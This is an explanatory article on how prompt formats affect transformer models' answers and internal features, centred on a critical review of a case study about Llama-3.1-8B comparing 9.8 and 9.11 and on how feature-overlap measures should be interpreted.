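# Shared features across prompt formats in transformers: overlap, separation by layer, and whether one format can be changed alone

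## Prompt formats, features and three meanings of "entangled"

A prompt format is the wording and markup placed around a question without changing its content. For example, a user can give a large language model the same arithmetic problem inside a chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's), after a bare "Q:", or above four lettered options. Models often answer differently when the format changes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, look for the cause inside the network.

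*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, rated the similarity of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the prompt used a yes/no question instead of the scale, the model answered "No". Because 3 is the middle of the scale, the two answers don't flatly contradict each other, but they do conflict if 3 is read as "fairly similar".

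Suppose the yes/no version is faulty and the rating version works. Retraining the whole model could harm the working version and everything else the model does, so it would be better to repair only the faulty format. Feldhus and colleagues think this is feasible in their case because, on their account, both formats share the parts that form the judgement, and the inconsistency arises later, where format-specific parts turn the judgement into an answer. But *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), a case study of a model that ranks 9.11 above 9.8 only in some formats, describes the formats' internal features as separating and then "re-entangling" at a later layer. The word suggests that one format can't be changed without affecting the other. Whether the measurement supports that reading depends on what "entangled" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

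### How much format alone changes accuracy

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, kept the questions and worked examples in a prompt fixed and changed only the character separating the examples. They tried 30 characters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst characters was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The 70B version of Llama scored higher but was just as sensitive to the choice of character.

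Part of any such gap can come from the scoring. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions in five wrappers and found an average accuracy range of 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Phi-4. When the wrapper called for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs with a markdown code fence, the parser could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. This low score reflects a failure to follow instructions and gives almost no evidence about whether Phi-4 knew the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the same point more generally. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 templates when they scored it by the likelihood of each option. When a second language model judged the answers by meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

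It therefore makes sense to check the scorer before examining the model's internals. Still, average accuracy can stay steady across templates while many individual answers switch between right and wrong. In a study by Hua and colleagues, human annotators found that only 73% of questions kept the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on the hard science set GPQA-Diamond. The models decoded greedily, with no random sampling, so the templates caused those switches. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) similarly reports that the interaction between template and example accounts for 54% of per-example variability, and that a single template is rarely best or worst for every example. A "bad format" is therefore often bad for some questions and good for others, which makes it harder to fix than the averages suggest.

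Larger changes of format produce larger gaps, but these are harder to interpret. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.1% of items in at least one of the four formats and 6.7% in all four. Guessing inflates the higher figure, because an item counted as solved in a format if the model got two of three paraphrases right, and random guessing would achieve that on half the true/false items. Removing the options also changes the task from recognising an answer to producing one.

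Newer models can also be sensitive to the prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on a legal classification task where about half the correct answers are "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time under a prompt with worked examples and 45.5% under a simpler prompt. By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 97–99% on a law-school admission test under every prompt condition, though scores that high leave little room for differences between prompts.

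*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points. The two versions also used different scoring methods, and Gringras attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure, not to a change in how safe the models are.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, splits a prompt into tokens and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a common subject of this research, this vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

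Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. First, its attention heads (32 per layer in this model) bring in information from earlier positions. Then its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer never overwrites the stream, although it can add a vector that cancels what an earlier layer added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

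A model processes two formats of the same question with the same weights, so only the vectors differ. If a chat prompt and a bare prompt rely on different heads, it is because the same heads respond differently to each prompt's vectors.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most work on the residual stream assumes that a feature, meaning some recognisable property of the input, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector a is then approximately a weighted sum:

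a ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

Each d is a unit vector giving a feature's direction, and each α is the strength of that feature on this token. Most strengths are zero on any given token.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) defines interference between two features as a non-zero inner product of their directions. If only the first two features are active, projecting a onto d₁ gives α₁ + α₂(d₁·d₂). With an inner product of 0.1 and a second feature of strength 5, the first feature appears to have strength 0.5 even when it is absent. Models can still work despite this interference because few features are active at once and the typical overlap is small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.016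 in absolute value.

To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large sample of activations from one layer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, set out the standard form, here with z for the list of strengths:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
â = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc turns the activation into feature strengths, and σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder W_dec rebuilds the activation as â, and its columns are the directions d. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises active features, so only a few features are active on each token. One published SAE for layer 3 of the small model Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features, and about 59 are active on an average token.

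Each layer normally gets its own SAE, trained separately, and the feature numbers are arbitrary. A researcher can compute what share of active features two formats have in common at each layer, but matching numbers at different layers, such as feature 6510 at layers 3 and 10, are no evidence that the same feature has recurred.

The lists can also miss information. In that layer-3 SAE, feature 6510 is active on words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to the word "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from feature 1085, its effect on the model's spelling answer disappeared. They call this absorption. Two prompts can therefore carry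 the same fact even when their lists contain different features.

The reconstruction is also not accurate enough to replace the model's own activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a case where inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its text prediction to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the question of whether such dictionaries recover the model's own directions or mixtures of them among the field's negative findings.

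### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from one layer's activations, such as whether a word starts with S or whether a prompt uses a chat template. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

Ablation sets a component or feature to zero or another fixed value and records how the output changes. If the behaviour collapses, what was ablated mattered, at least in the crude sense that the model needed it.

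Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the average output of selected attention heads on instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") and, separately, on lists of examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The two averages raised accuracy by similar amounts when inserted into a bare prompt ("Japan:"), which is evidence that the heads supply much the same signal in both styles.

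Steering adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Feldhus and colleagues steered one attention head in layer 45 of Gemma-3-12B on the two sentences about the lake, which raised the rating from 3 to 4.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats patching, ablation and steering as tests of a hypothesis, and holds that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. A result about one format on one set of questions therefore may not hold for other formats or questions.

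### Three meanings of "entangled"

*Feature overlap* means that two formats activate many of the same features at a given layer. Sandoval uses this sense when describing formats as re-entangling. *Geometric overlap* means that the directions the two formats use are not at right angles. *Causal entanglement* means that changing what drives the behaviour in one format also changes the behaviour in the other. Researchers can observe the first two without intervening on the model, but to establish causal entanglement they must intervene and then run both formats.

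None of the three meanings implies another without further argument. For example, two versions of a question about decimals may have high feature overlap because both activate features for digits, comparison and English text, but many of these features may not influence the answer. Those that do can still be active at different strengths. Yang and colleagues found that instructions and example lists shared 73% of the heads that represent the task, and that prompts with correct answers activated those heads more strongly than prompts with wrong ones.

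Low feature overlap doesn't guarantee independence either. A chat prompt and a bare prompt might activate completely different features at layer 7 that all feed into the same attention head at layer 9. Disabling that head would change the model's output for both formats.

The effect of geometric overlap depends on its size. Subtracting s units of d₁ from the stream shifts the reading along d₂ by s times their cosine. For s = 5 and a cosine of 0.016, the shift is 0.08, which is probably too small to change an answer unless the model was already close to switching. At a cosine of 0.6, the shift is 3, which could well change the answer. Even when the two directions are orthogonal, changing one feature can alter the other's effect, because an MLP can combine both in a single output. Geometric overlap also doesn't determine whether two formats share features. They can activate an identical set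 of mutually orthogonal features, or separate sets whose directions have positive cosines with each other.

To infer causal entanglement from feature overlap, we also need to know that the shared feature drives the answer in both formats and that the intervention alters that feature in both. The second condition fails for a patch applied only during chat prompts, which leaves bare prompts unchanged however much the two formats have in common. Causal entanglement is therefore always relative to a kind of change that applies in both formats, such as an edit to the weights or a vector added on every prompt.

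A claim that two formats are causally entangled also needs a baseline, because deleting parts of a network damages it whatever those parts were for. Feldhus and colleagues, who ask whether judging is entangled with factual knowledge, count the two as entangled only when removing the judging components hurts more than removing an equal number of random ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the judging components cut accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, but random removals cut it to about 20%, so this result does not count as entanglement. On Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% for random removals, and they call the two entangled in that model.

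## The case report: 9.8 against 9.11 in Llama-3.1-8B

The "re-entangling" claim comes from Sandoval's August 2025 study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version Meta tuned to follow instructions. Sandoval also reports a repair for the 9.11 error that works every time. Nearly all the results concern one question asked of one model, and several of the reported numbers contradict each other.

### Three prompts for one question

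The simple prompt is "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:". The Q&A prompt puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on a new line after it, and the chat prompt places the question inside Llama's official template. Sandoval reports that the model was wrong 0% of the time with the simple prompt, 100% with Q&A and 95% with chat, across 1,000 runs of each prompt.

Those 1,000 runs amount to roughly one observation. The model decoded greedily, with a fixed seed and one prompt per batch, so every run repeated the same calculation. This shows that the output is stable, but not how often the model errs on questions of this kind. Sandoval's confidence interval for the repair, 99.7% to 100%, would be right only if the 1,000 trials were independent.

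The chat figure is odd for the same reason. Identical runs should all be correct or all be wrong, so the rate should be 0% or 100%. Tiny numerical differences on a GPU can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, but these settings were meant to prevent that. Sandoval gives the chat rate as 100% in the introduction and an appendix. A side comparison of six models has a similar problem. With 10 runs per model, an error rate of 85% or 95% is impossible, yet the table contains several such rates. It's therefore hard to rely on the comparison's finding that instruction tuning cut the error rate in one Gemma model from 80% to 5% but slightly raised it in Llama-3.1-8B.

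The paper is also inconsistent about which prompt fails. In the main text, "Q: ... A:" always produces the wrong answer. In the appendix on neuron experiments, Sandoval prints "Q: ... A:" as the "Good State" prompt, calls it the simple format, and reports that it always produces the right answer. As printed, the two strings differ only in a line break before the "A:". One character can change a model's answer, as the study of separators between worked examples found, but Sandoval never distinguishes the two strings, and text left over from an earlier draft seems a more likely explanation. Either way, where the paper compares a "correct" run with a "wrong" run without naming the prompts, readers can't be sure which two formats it compares.

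Other researchers have explained the error without reference to format. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization: 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model compares the last tokens. An example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the same mistake in Qwen2.5-7B's step-by-step comparison of 9.11 and 9.8, which concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Sandoval starts from a related finding by Levy and Geva, who argued in 2025 that models represent numbers digit by digit and not by value.

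These accounts may well explain why the comparison is difficult. They don't explain why the result depends on format, because the two numbers should split into the same tokens in all three prompts. They also predict too many errors. Sandoval reports that Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both the simple and the Q&A format, even though comparing 7 with 12 would have given the wrong answer.

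### Counting shared features

Sandoval compared the formats' internal features using Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs with 32,768 features per layer, 50 of which are active on each token. At each layer, Sandoval counted how many of the top 20 features from the correct run were also in the top 20 from the wrong run.

| Layer | Shared features out of 20 | Overlap | Sandoval's description |
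|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 10% | Maximum separation |
| 10 | 16 | 80% | Maximum re-entanglement |
| 13 | 8 | 40% | Middle processing |
| 14 | 12 | 60% | Moderate overlap |
| 25 | 12 | 60% | Decision point |
| 31 | 16 | 80% | Output entanglement |

Each percentage is the number of shared entries divided by 20, the length of one list. A Jaccard index would be lower because it divides by the size of the union of the two lists. A figure in the paper shows about 60% overlap in layers 0 to 6. Sandoval interprets the results to mean that the model first processes the two formats alike, separates them at layers 7 and 8, and then has to bring them back together at layer 10 to produce an answer.

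The increase from 2 shared features to 16 is large enough that swapping one or two features in either list wouldn't remove it. But the counts come from one pair of prompts about one question, and the account fits them only up to layer 10. By layer 13 the overlap has halved, and then it rises again. Layer 31 has the same 80% overlap as layer 10, although Sandoval chose layer 10 for closer study because its overlap was highest, and connects that overlap with the success of the repair there. The repair experiments covered only layers 4 to 30, so nobody knows whether layer 31 would have behaved the same way.

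The SAEs also come from a slightly different model. Neuronpedia's *LLAMA3.1-8B · 19-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K · 25523*, a page on one feature in this collection, labels the underlying model "Base", meaning Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning. Sandoval applied the SAEs to the Instruct version, which is reasonable only if the features carry over to it.

If both runs use mostly the same features at layer 10, the different answers need another explanation. Sandoval proposes "differential amplification", in which the same features are active in both formats but at different strengths. At layer 13, feature 25523 has a strength of 15.1 in the wrong run and 9.8 in the correct one, and feature 22441 has 4.6 in the wrong run and 2.8 in the correct one. At layer 29, the difference is reversed for feature 26231, which has a strength of 6.8 in the wrong run and 19.0 in the correct one.

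An explanation of this type could be right. The comparison of instructions with example lists also found shared attention heads working at different strengths. But Sandoval describes these features in two incompatible ways. In the appendix, features 25523 and 22441 are in layer 13 and handle numbers. In the main text, features with the same IDs are in layer 10, where one detects the Q&A format and the other a question prefix. These are amplified 1.53 and 1.64 times. The appendix strengths give ratios of 1.54 and 1.64, so these appear to be the same measurements assigned to two different layers.

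Whether the finding is interesting depends on the feature's label. We would expect a Q&A prompt to activate a Q&A detector more strongly than another prompt does, and that would tell us nothing about decimals. But if the prompt strengthens a feature that handles magnitudes, that could be part of the cause. We can't tell what the feature does from its number alone. At layer 19, Neuronpedia's automatic description of feature 25523 is about names of organizations, places and notable people.

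Sandoval acknowledges that the feature descriptions are based on when the features are active, and leaves ablating the features to future work. Without that experiment, the amplification is only known to correlate with the wrong answer.

A second search, using an automated method for finding circuits, found the same main connections for the correct and incorrect answers. Sandoval takes this as independent confirmation that the model uses the same components for both formats. But the search was coarse, and a coarse enough search would find the same connections for almost any two prompts about the same thing. Individual neurons did differ. In layer 25, one was five times as active for the correct answer, and another was four times as active for the incorrect one.

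### Whole layers and single neurons

Sandoval first used the logit lens to look for the layer where the runs diverge. This technique converts a middle layer's vector into next-token probabilities as though it came from the last layer. At layer 25 of the simple run, "9" became the most likely next token, with a probability of 22.2% according to the paper's text and 58.5% according to its figure. At the same layer of the Q&A run, "both" had a probability of 36.5% and "9" only 0.3%. Because "9.8" and "9.11" start with the same token, a high probability for "9" shows that the model is about to name one of the numbers, but not which one. The paper nonetheless describes layer 25 as the point where the simple run commits to the correct answer, "9.8".

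Sandoval first attempted a repair in this region by copying a layer's whole activation from the simple run into the Q&A run, but the model produced strings such as "://://php". Patching other layers, from 4 to 15 and from 20 to 30, also produced gibberish. Sandoval concludes that the two formats use incompatible representations.

Misaligned words could also explain why the output broke down, even if the two runs use perfectly compatible representations. The patches matched tokens by position, counting from the start of the prompt and stopping at the end of the shorter one. The Q&A prompt begins with an extra "Q:", which is probably two tokens, so the vector for "bigger" in the simple run would land where the Q&A prompt has "Which". Patching between matching words would have distinguished the explanations, but Sandoval doesn't report doing this.

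Sandoval next tried changing individual neurons. Sandoval picked the eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 whose activation at the end of the prompt rose most from the working prompt to the chat prompt, and called them the "Hijacker Circuit". The ablation experiment fixed all eight at a set value, from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.25, with 20 generations at each step. Sandoval measured how often the model gave the wrong answer and how often its output stopped making sense, and found no setting that gave an acceptable repair.

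The steering experiment used the same neurons. Sandoval subtracted each neuron's activation in the wrong run from its activation in the correct run, multiplied the difference by up to 10, and added the result during the wrong run. The success rate was 0%. Most of the neurons had nearly the same activation in both runs, and the differences Sandoval highlighted were only 0.064 and 0.113.

Sandoval calls this failure "strong evidence for irremediable entanglement", arguing that the neurons that cause the error are also needed for correct answers, so suppressing the error would damage those answers too. I don't think the experiment supports this. Neurons that behave almost identically in a right and a wrong run are unlikely to cause the difference, and a steering vector close to zero has almost no effect.

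Sandoval also does not report ablating the eight neurons during the working prompt and counting the errors. That test would be needed to show that the repair damages correct processing.

Earlier work had some success reducing the same error by adjusting neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the model they had fine-tuned to write them. Their lab, Transluce, used this database to build Monitor, a tool for finding neurons by topic and turning them up or down. According to Sandoval, Monitor flagged neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses when the model compared 9.8 with 9.11, and turning them down reduced the error rate by 21%. The connection makes some sense, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September.

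A 21% reduction leaves most of the errors, and Sandoval doesn't report what happened to other prompts. But even a partial repair at the level of neurons is hard to reconcile with the idea that neuron-level repairs of this error must fail. The eight neurons chosen by their difference in activation may have been the wrong ones.

### The layer-10 repair

Sandoval then patched only the attention part of a layer and let the MLP process the result in its original context. At layer 10, the model answered correctly in all 1,000 runs. Patches at layers 11 to 28 left the error in place, and patches at layers 6 to 9 either did the same or gave ambiguous output. Patching a single head, only the MLP, or the whole layer at layer 10 didn't work. The opposite patch, from the Q&A run into the simple run, made the model answer incorrectly every time.

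This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it comes from an intervention that works in both directions. Sandoval also ruled out the simpler explanation that format tokens caused the error by drawing attention away from the numbers. That explanation was plausible because these tokens received 75.6% of layer 10's attention in the failing prompt and 59.4% in the working one, but the error remained when Sandoval varied their share between 40% and 60%.

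But the question has only two plausible answers, so any disturbance that flips the model's choice will look like a repair in one direction and like a cause of the error in the other. Disturbance is a serious possibility because the patch has the same alignment problem as the whole-layer patches. It would help to ask about "9.11 or 9.8" in reverse order, in case the patch only biases the model towards the first number, and to copy attention from an unrelated prompt. Both controls are easy, but the paper includes neither for this repair. The failures at layers 9 and 11 do show that disturbing attention at an arbitrary layer isn't enough.

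It's also unclear what the patch replaced. An attention head computes weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier token, then uses them to combine information from those tokens into an output. Sandoval describes copying the output in one section, but copying the weights in the section on individual heads and in the reproducibility notes. Copying the output brings in information computed under the other prompt, whereas copying the weights changes only where the heads draw information from. Success from copying the weights would therefore be much more specific evidence about the cause.

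As a check, Sandoval tried four other comparisons. The model answered three of them correctly in both formats (8.7 against 8.12, 7.85 against 7.9, and 3.4 against 3.25), so there was nothing to repair. It got 10.9 against 10.11 wrong in the Q&A format, and the layer-10 patch had a success rate of 0% there. Of the five pairs tested, two showed the error, and the patch repaired only the one Sandoval had used to find the repair.

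The text nevertheless describes the intervention as succeeding "whenever the bug manifests (80% of tested pairs)". That figure seems to count the three pairs without an error as successes. Sandoval suggests that the intervention failed on 10.9 against 10.11 because two-digit numbers split into tokens differently. That may be true, but it would mean the repair works only for a very narrow set of comparisons. Searching about 25 layers for one that flips a single answer can easily turn up a layer that matters only for that answer.

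Even if this patch were completely reliable, it wouldn't be a practical way to fix the model's answers. It needs activations from a run in which the model has already processed the question in the working format, and anyone who can do that run can read the answer from it. The patch is useful for locating a cause of the error. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, describes it as a fix with a "60% accuracy improvement" that leaves overall performance unaffected. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that the patch had to replace, and the paper doesn't test the patched model on other tasks.

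### Eight even-numbered heads

The heads in layer 10 are numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 and that no subset achieves even partial success. But a few lines later, and throughout the rest of the paper, Sandoval claims that any eight even-numbered heads are enough, that seven or fewer always fail, and that no combination of odd-numbered heads works. From this result, which gives the paper its title, Sandoval concludes that even heads compare numbers, that odd heads do something else, and that transformers in general may divide computation by head number.

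Nothing in the architecture suggests why they would. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the model family, lists 32 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads for the 8B model. Keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values are the information it takes from them. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) explains that every four heads share one set of keys and values in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Weight Patching* (2026) confirms the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B.

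The groups are usually consecutive, so heads 0, 1, 2 and 3 share one set of keys and values, and each group contains two even heads and two odd ones. Heads in a group can still do different jobs, because each has its own queries and output weights. But their numbering within the group is arbitrary. Swapping all the weights of heads 0 and 1 would turn an even head into an odd one without changing what the model computes. If 16 of the 32 heads mattered for this comparison and training made every position equally likely, the chance that they would be the even-numbered ones would be about 1 in 600 million. An error in how the code selects heads is a more likely explanation, and the first thing to check.

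Other results in the paper fit poorly with the claim:

- The figure on individual heads has every even head succeeding 100% of the time on its own, although the text puts the minimum at eight.
- The head with the largest difference in attention between the formats is number 27, which is odd.
- Sandoval reports that 59% of the heads in layer 10 show "bug fixing patterns". That is 19 heads, so at least three must be odd.

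The amount of testing is also puzzling. Sandoval describes trying every subset of the 16 even heads and every subset of the 16 odd heads 50 times each, which comes to about 6.6 million generations. The paper gives the total computing time as four to five hours and the batch size as 1, which would require more than 360 generations per second from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Elsewhere, the paper gives the total as "more than 3,000 trials".

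To explain the threshold, Sandoval proposes that a correct comparison needs five particular SAE features and that each even head contributes to two or three of them, so that eight heads guarantee all five and seven guarantee only four. This explanation fails if one head is enough to activate a feature. In any set of eight heads that covers all five features, one head covers at least two, and the other three features need at most one more head each. Four heads would therefore be enough, and any set of seven that included those four would succeed, but Sandoval reports that no set of seven did.

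Greedy decoding, which always outputs the token with the highest score, can produce a sharp threshold like this one from smooth changes inside the model. It can also produce the paper's other threshold, where replacing less than 60% of the attention pattern never worked and replacing 60% or more always did. Sandoval infers that the model switches between "discrete computational modes". But if a patch gradually raises the score of the right answer, the output stays wrong until that score overtakes the wrong answer's, so accuracy on a single question jumps from 0% to 100%. Plotting the difference between the two scores would have shown whether anything inside the model jumped too.

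Sandoval also suggests that using only eight heads for numerical tasks could save 75% of attention computation. The experiment doesn't show this, because the other 24 heads in that layer kept running, as did every head in the other 31 layers.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have posted on arXiv a replication of the layer-10 repair or the even-head result. Sandoval links to code through an anonymous address, and the model is freely available, so checking the main results shouldn't take long. The links to the stored activations and the interactive demo still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

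### Irremediable entanglement and a perfect repair

Sandoval draws two conclusions that sound incompatible. In the appendix, Sandoval calls the formats irremediably entangled and argues that ablating the features behind the error would damage the model's handling of the question in every format. Yet the repair is described as perfect in the abstract. One figure caption combines the two claims, referring to the "irremediable entanglement that enables" the targeted intervention.

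The two claims can be reconciled if the first is made much narrower. Sandoval does this in the main text, where the difficulty is finding the right scale for an intervention: whole layers are too coarse, single heads and neurons are too fine, and the attention part of one layer is about right. On this reading, "irremediable" means that editing eight neurons and patching whole layers did not fix the error. That is an ordinary negative result. It is compatible with success elsewhere, and it gives no reason to think that the next neuron-level edit would also fail.

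Sandoval uses the 80% feature overlap at layer 10 to explain both why removing features must fail and why patching attention succeeds. If high overlap is compatible with both outcomes, measuring it doesn't help predict whether a repair will work. Sandoval also didn't test the prediction about removing features, since no experiment removed any.

The successful patch doesn't show that the formats are independent, because it applied only to the Q&A run. A lasting repair would have to change components that the model uses for both formats. The reverse patch is more informative here than any of the overlap counts. If its result holds up, layer 10's attention influences the answer in the simple format as well as in Q&A, and a permanent change to those heads could easily alter both.

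## What feature overlap between two formats measures

Sandoval's evidence for "re-entangling" is the number of features that two top-20 lists share. That number depends on the formula, the length of the lists, the token at which the researcher reads the features, and the SAE that defines them. Changing any one of these can change the result substantially, even though none of them is part of how the model answers the question.

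### Counting shared features

Take the k strongest features at one layer for each of two formats. If the two lists have m features in common, the top-k overlap is

O = m / k

The Jaccard index divides by the size of the union instead, which is 2k − m:

J = m / (2k − m)

With 20 features per list, this is m / (40 − m). The four values in Sandoval's table convert as follows:

| Shared features (m) | Top-20 overlap | Jaccard index |
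|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 40% | 25.0% |
| 12 | 60% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 80% | 66.7% |

Both measures rank the layers in the same order, so the dip at layer 7 and the peak at layer 10 appear with either one. The choice of measure matters when comparing papers, because Sandoval's 80% and a Jaccard index of 0.67 from another study represent the same overlap. For two lists of equal length, O = 2J / (1 + J) converts the Jaccard index J back to the overlap O.

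Neither formula takes account of how strong the features are. A weighted version does, with aᵢ and bᵢ for the strength of feature i in the two runs:

J_w = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

For Sandoval's two amplified features, the plain Jaccard index is 1, because both are active in both runs. The weighted index, which uses their strengths, is (9.8 + 2.8) / (15.1 + 4.6), or 0.64. If this amplification explains the different answers, as Sandoval suggests, the plain index will not show it. A weakness of the weighted index is that doubling every strength in one of two identical runs lowers it from 1 to 0.5, even though the mix of features is the same.

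### The length of the list and the choice of token

Suppose an SAE finds these features at the last token of the simple prompt and of the Q&A prompt. The numbers are invented.

| What the feature responds to | Strength, simple | Strength, Q&A |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 12 | 11 |
| A question | 9 | 7 |
| Decimal numbers | 6 | 4 |
| A comparison | 5 | 5 |
| The word "Answer" | 4 | 0 |
| Text on a single line | 1 | 0 |
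| "A" used as a label | 0 | 10 |
| A question-and-answer layout | 0 | 8 |

The same activations give different overlaps depending on k, the number of top features compared. With k = 1, the overlap is 100%, because the English text feature ranks first in both lists. With k = 3, it falls to 33%, because two format features displace the question and decimals features from the Q&A list. With k = 6, it is 67%.

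Sandoval used k = 20, but the SAEs keep about 50 features active on each token. If both lists come from a single token, each leaves out about 30 active features, and including them could greatly change the overlap. At layer 7, the two top-20 lists contain 38 distinct features, so the two runs could have the same 50 active features in a different order. At layer 10, the runs could share as few as 16 of their 50. Layer 7, the layer with "maximum separation", could therefore have the higher overlap of the two, which may be unlikely but is consistent with the top-20 counts.

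The choice of token affects overlap just as much. In the invented example, the three strongest features at the last digit of "9.11" might be those for decimals, comparison and English text in both runs. The overlap at k = 3 would then be 100% at that digit and 33% at the end of the prompt. Some researchers avoid choosing a token by taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, but this favours features that respond to the question, which both prompts contain word for word.

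If the format instructions come after the question, feature overlap on the question's tokens is guaranteed to be 100% at every layer, even if the model answers differently in each format. A token in these models can draw information only from earlier tokens, so the model computes the same vectors for the question in both formats. Sandoval's Q&A and chat prompts put text before the question, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

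### What to compare an overlap with

Two random sets of 20 features from a dictionary of 32,768 share 20 × 20 / 32,768 features on average, or about 0.012. They would share two or more about once in 15,000 tries. Even layer 7 has far more overlap than expected by chance.

Comparing the overlap with that of randomly drawn features is too easy a test, because prompts don't activate features at random. Some features fire on almost any English text and others on almost any question, so any two prompts will share them. Three other comparisons are more useful.

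One baseline compares unrelated prompts, one in each format. Suppose a question about decimals has 80% feature overlap between the simple and Q&A formats, but the simple version also has 75% overlap with a Q&A question about French history. Very little of the 80% would then be related to decimals. Comparing different questions in the same format shows how much of the feature list stays the same when only the content changes. Comparing paraphrases in the same format gives a practical ceiling for overlap. If rewording a question changes the list as much as changing its format does, there is no special effect of format to explain.

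A simple correction for the overlap of unrelated prompts, O₀, is

(O − O₀) / (1 − O₀)

An overlap of 80% becomes 0.20 when corrected for a baseline of 75%, while an overlap of 40% becomes 0.33 when corrected for a baseline of 10%, so the layer with half the raw overlap has the higher score. Sandoval's counts can't be corrected this way because they come from a single question in two formats. The baseline could well differ from layer to layer.

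### How much a wrapper changes

The best available comparison with small edits is *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026). They took 1,000 short English prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater," and altered them in six ways. Using 27 published SAEs from eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the active features at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same in every version.

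| Change | Example | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Different word | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.776 |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.692 |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" in front | 0.394 |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window in front | 0.383 |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" in front | 0.381 |
| Distracting context | An instruction to ignore a note about bicycles in front | 0.361 |

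The format wrappers replaced about half of the active features, while changing a word replaced about 13%. An irrelevant sentence lowered the overlap just as much as a format wrapper did, so much of the drop could come from having any extra text nearby rather than from the format itself. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, blocking attention to the irrelevant sentence reduced the main feature changes at the target token to 5.5% of their original size, so those changes came mostly from attention heads bringing in information from the added text.

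Converted to a Jaccard index, Sandoval's peak at layer 10 is 0.67, close to the average after a punctuation edit. The dip at layer 7 is 0.05, far below the wrapper average of 0.38. The comparison is rough, because Mei and Ma counted all active features, averaged over layers and always read the same word. Still, it suggests that the dip needs explaining more than the peak does. Mei and Ma don't report the overlap between two unrelated sentences. If that were also near 0.38, the wrapper would have removed everything specific to the sentence.

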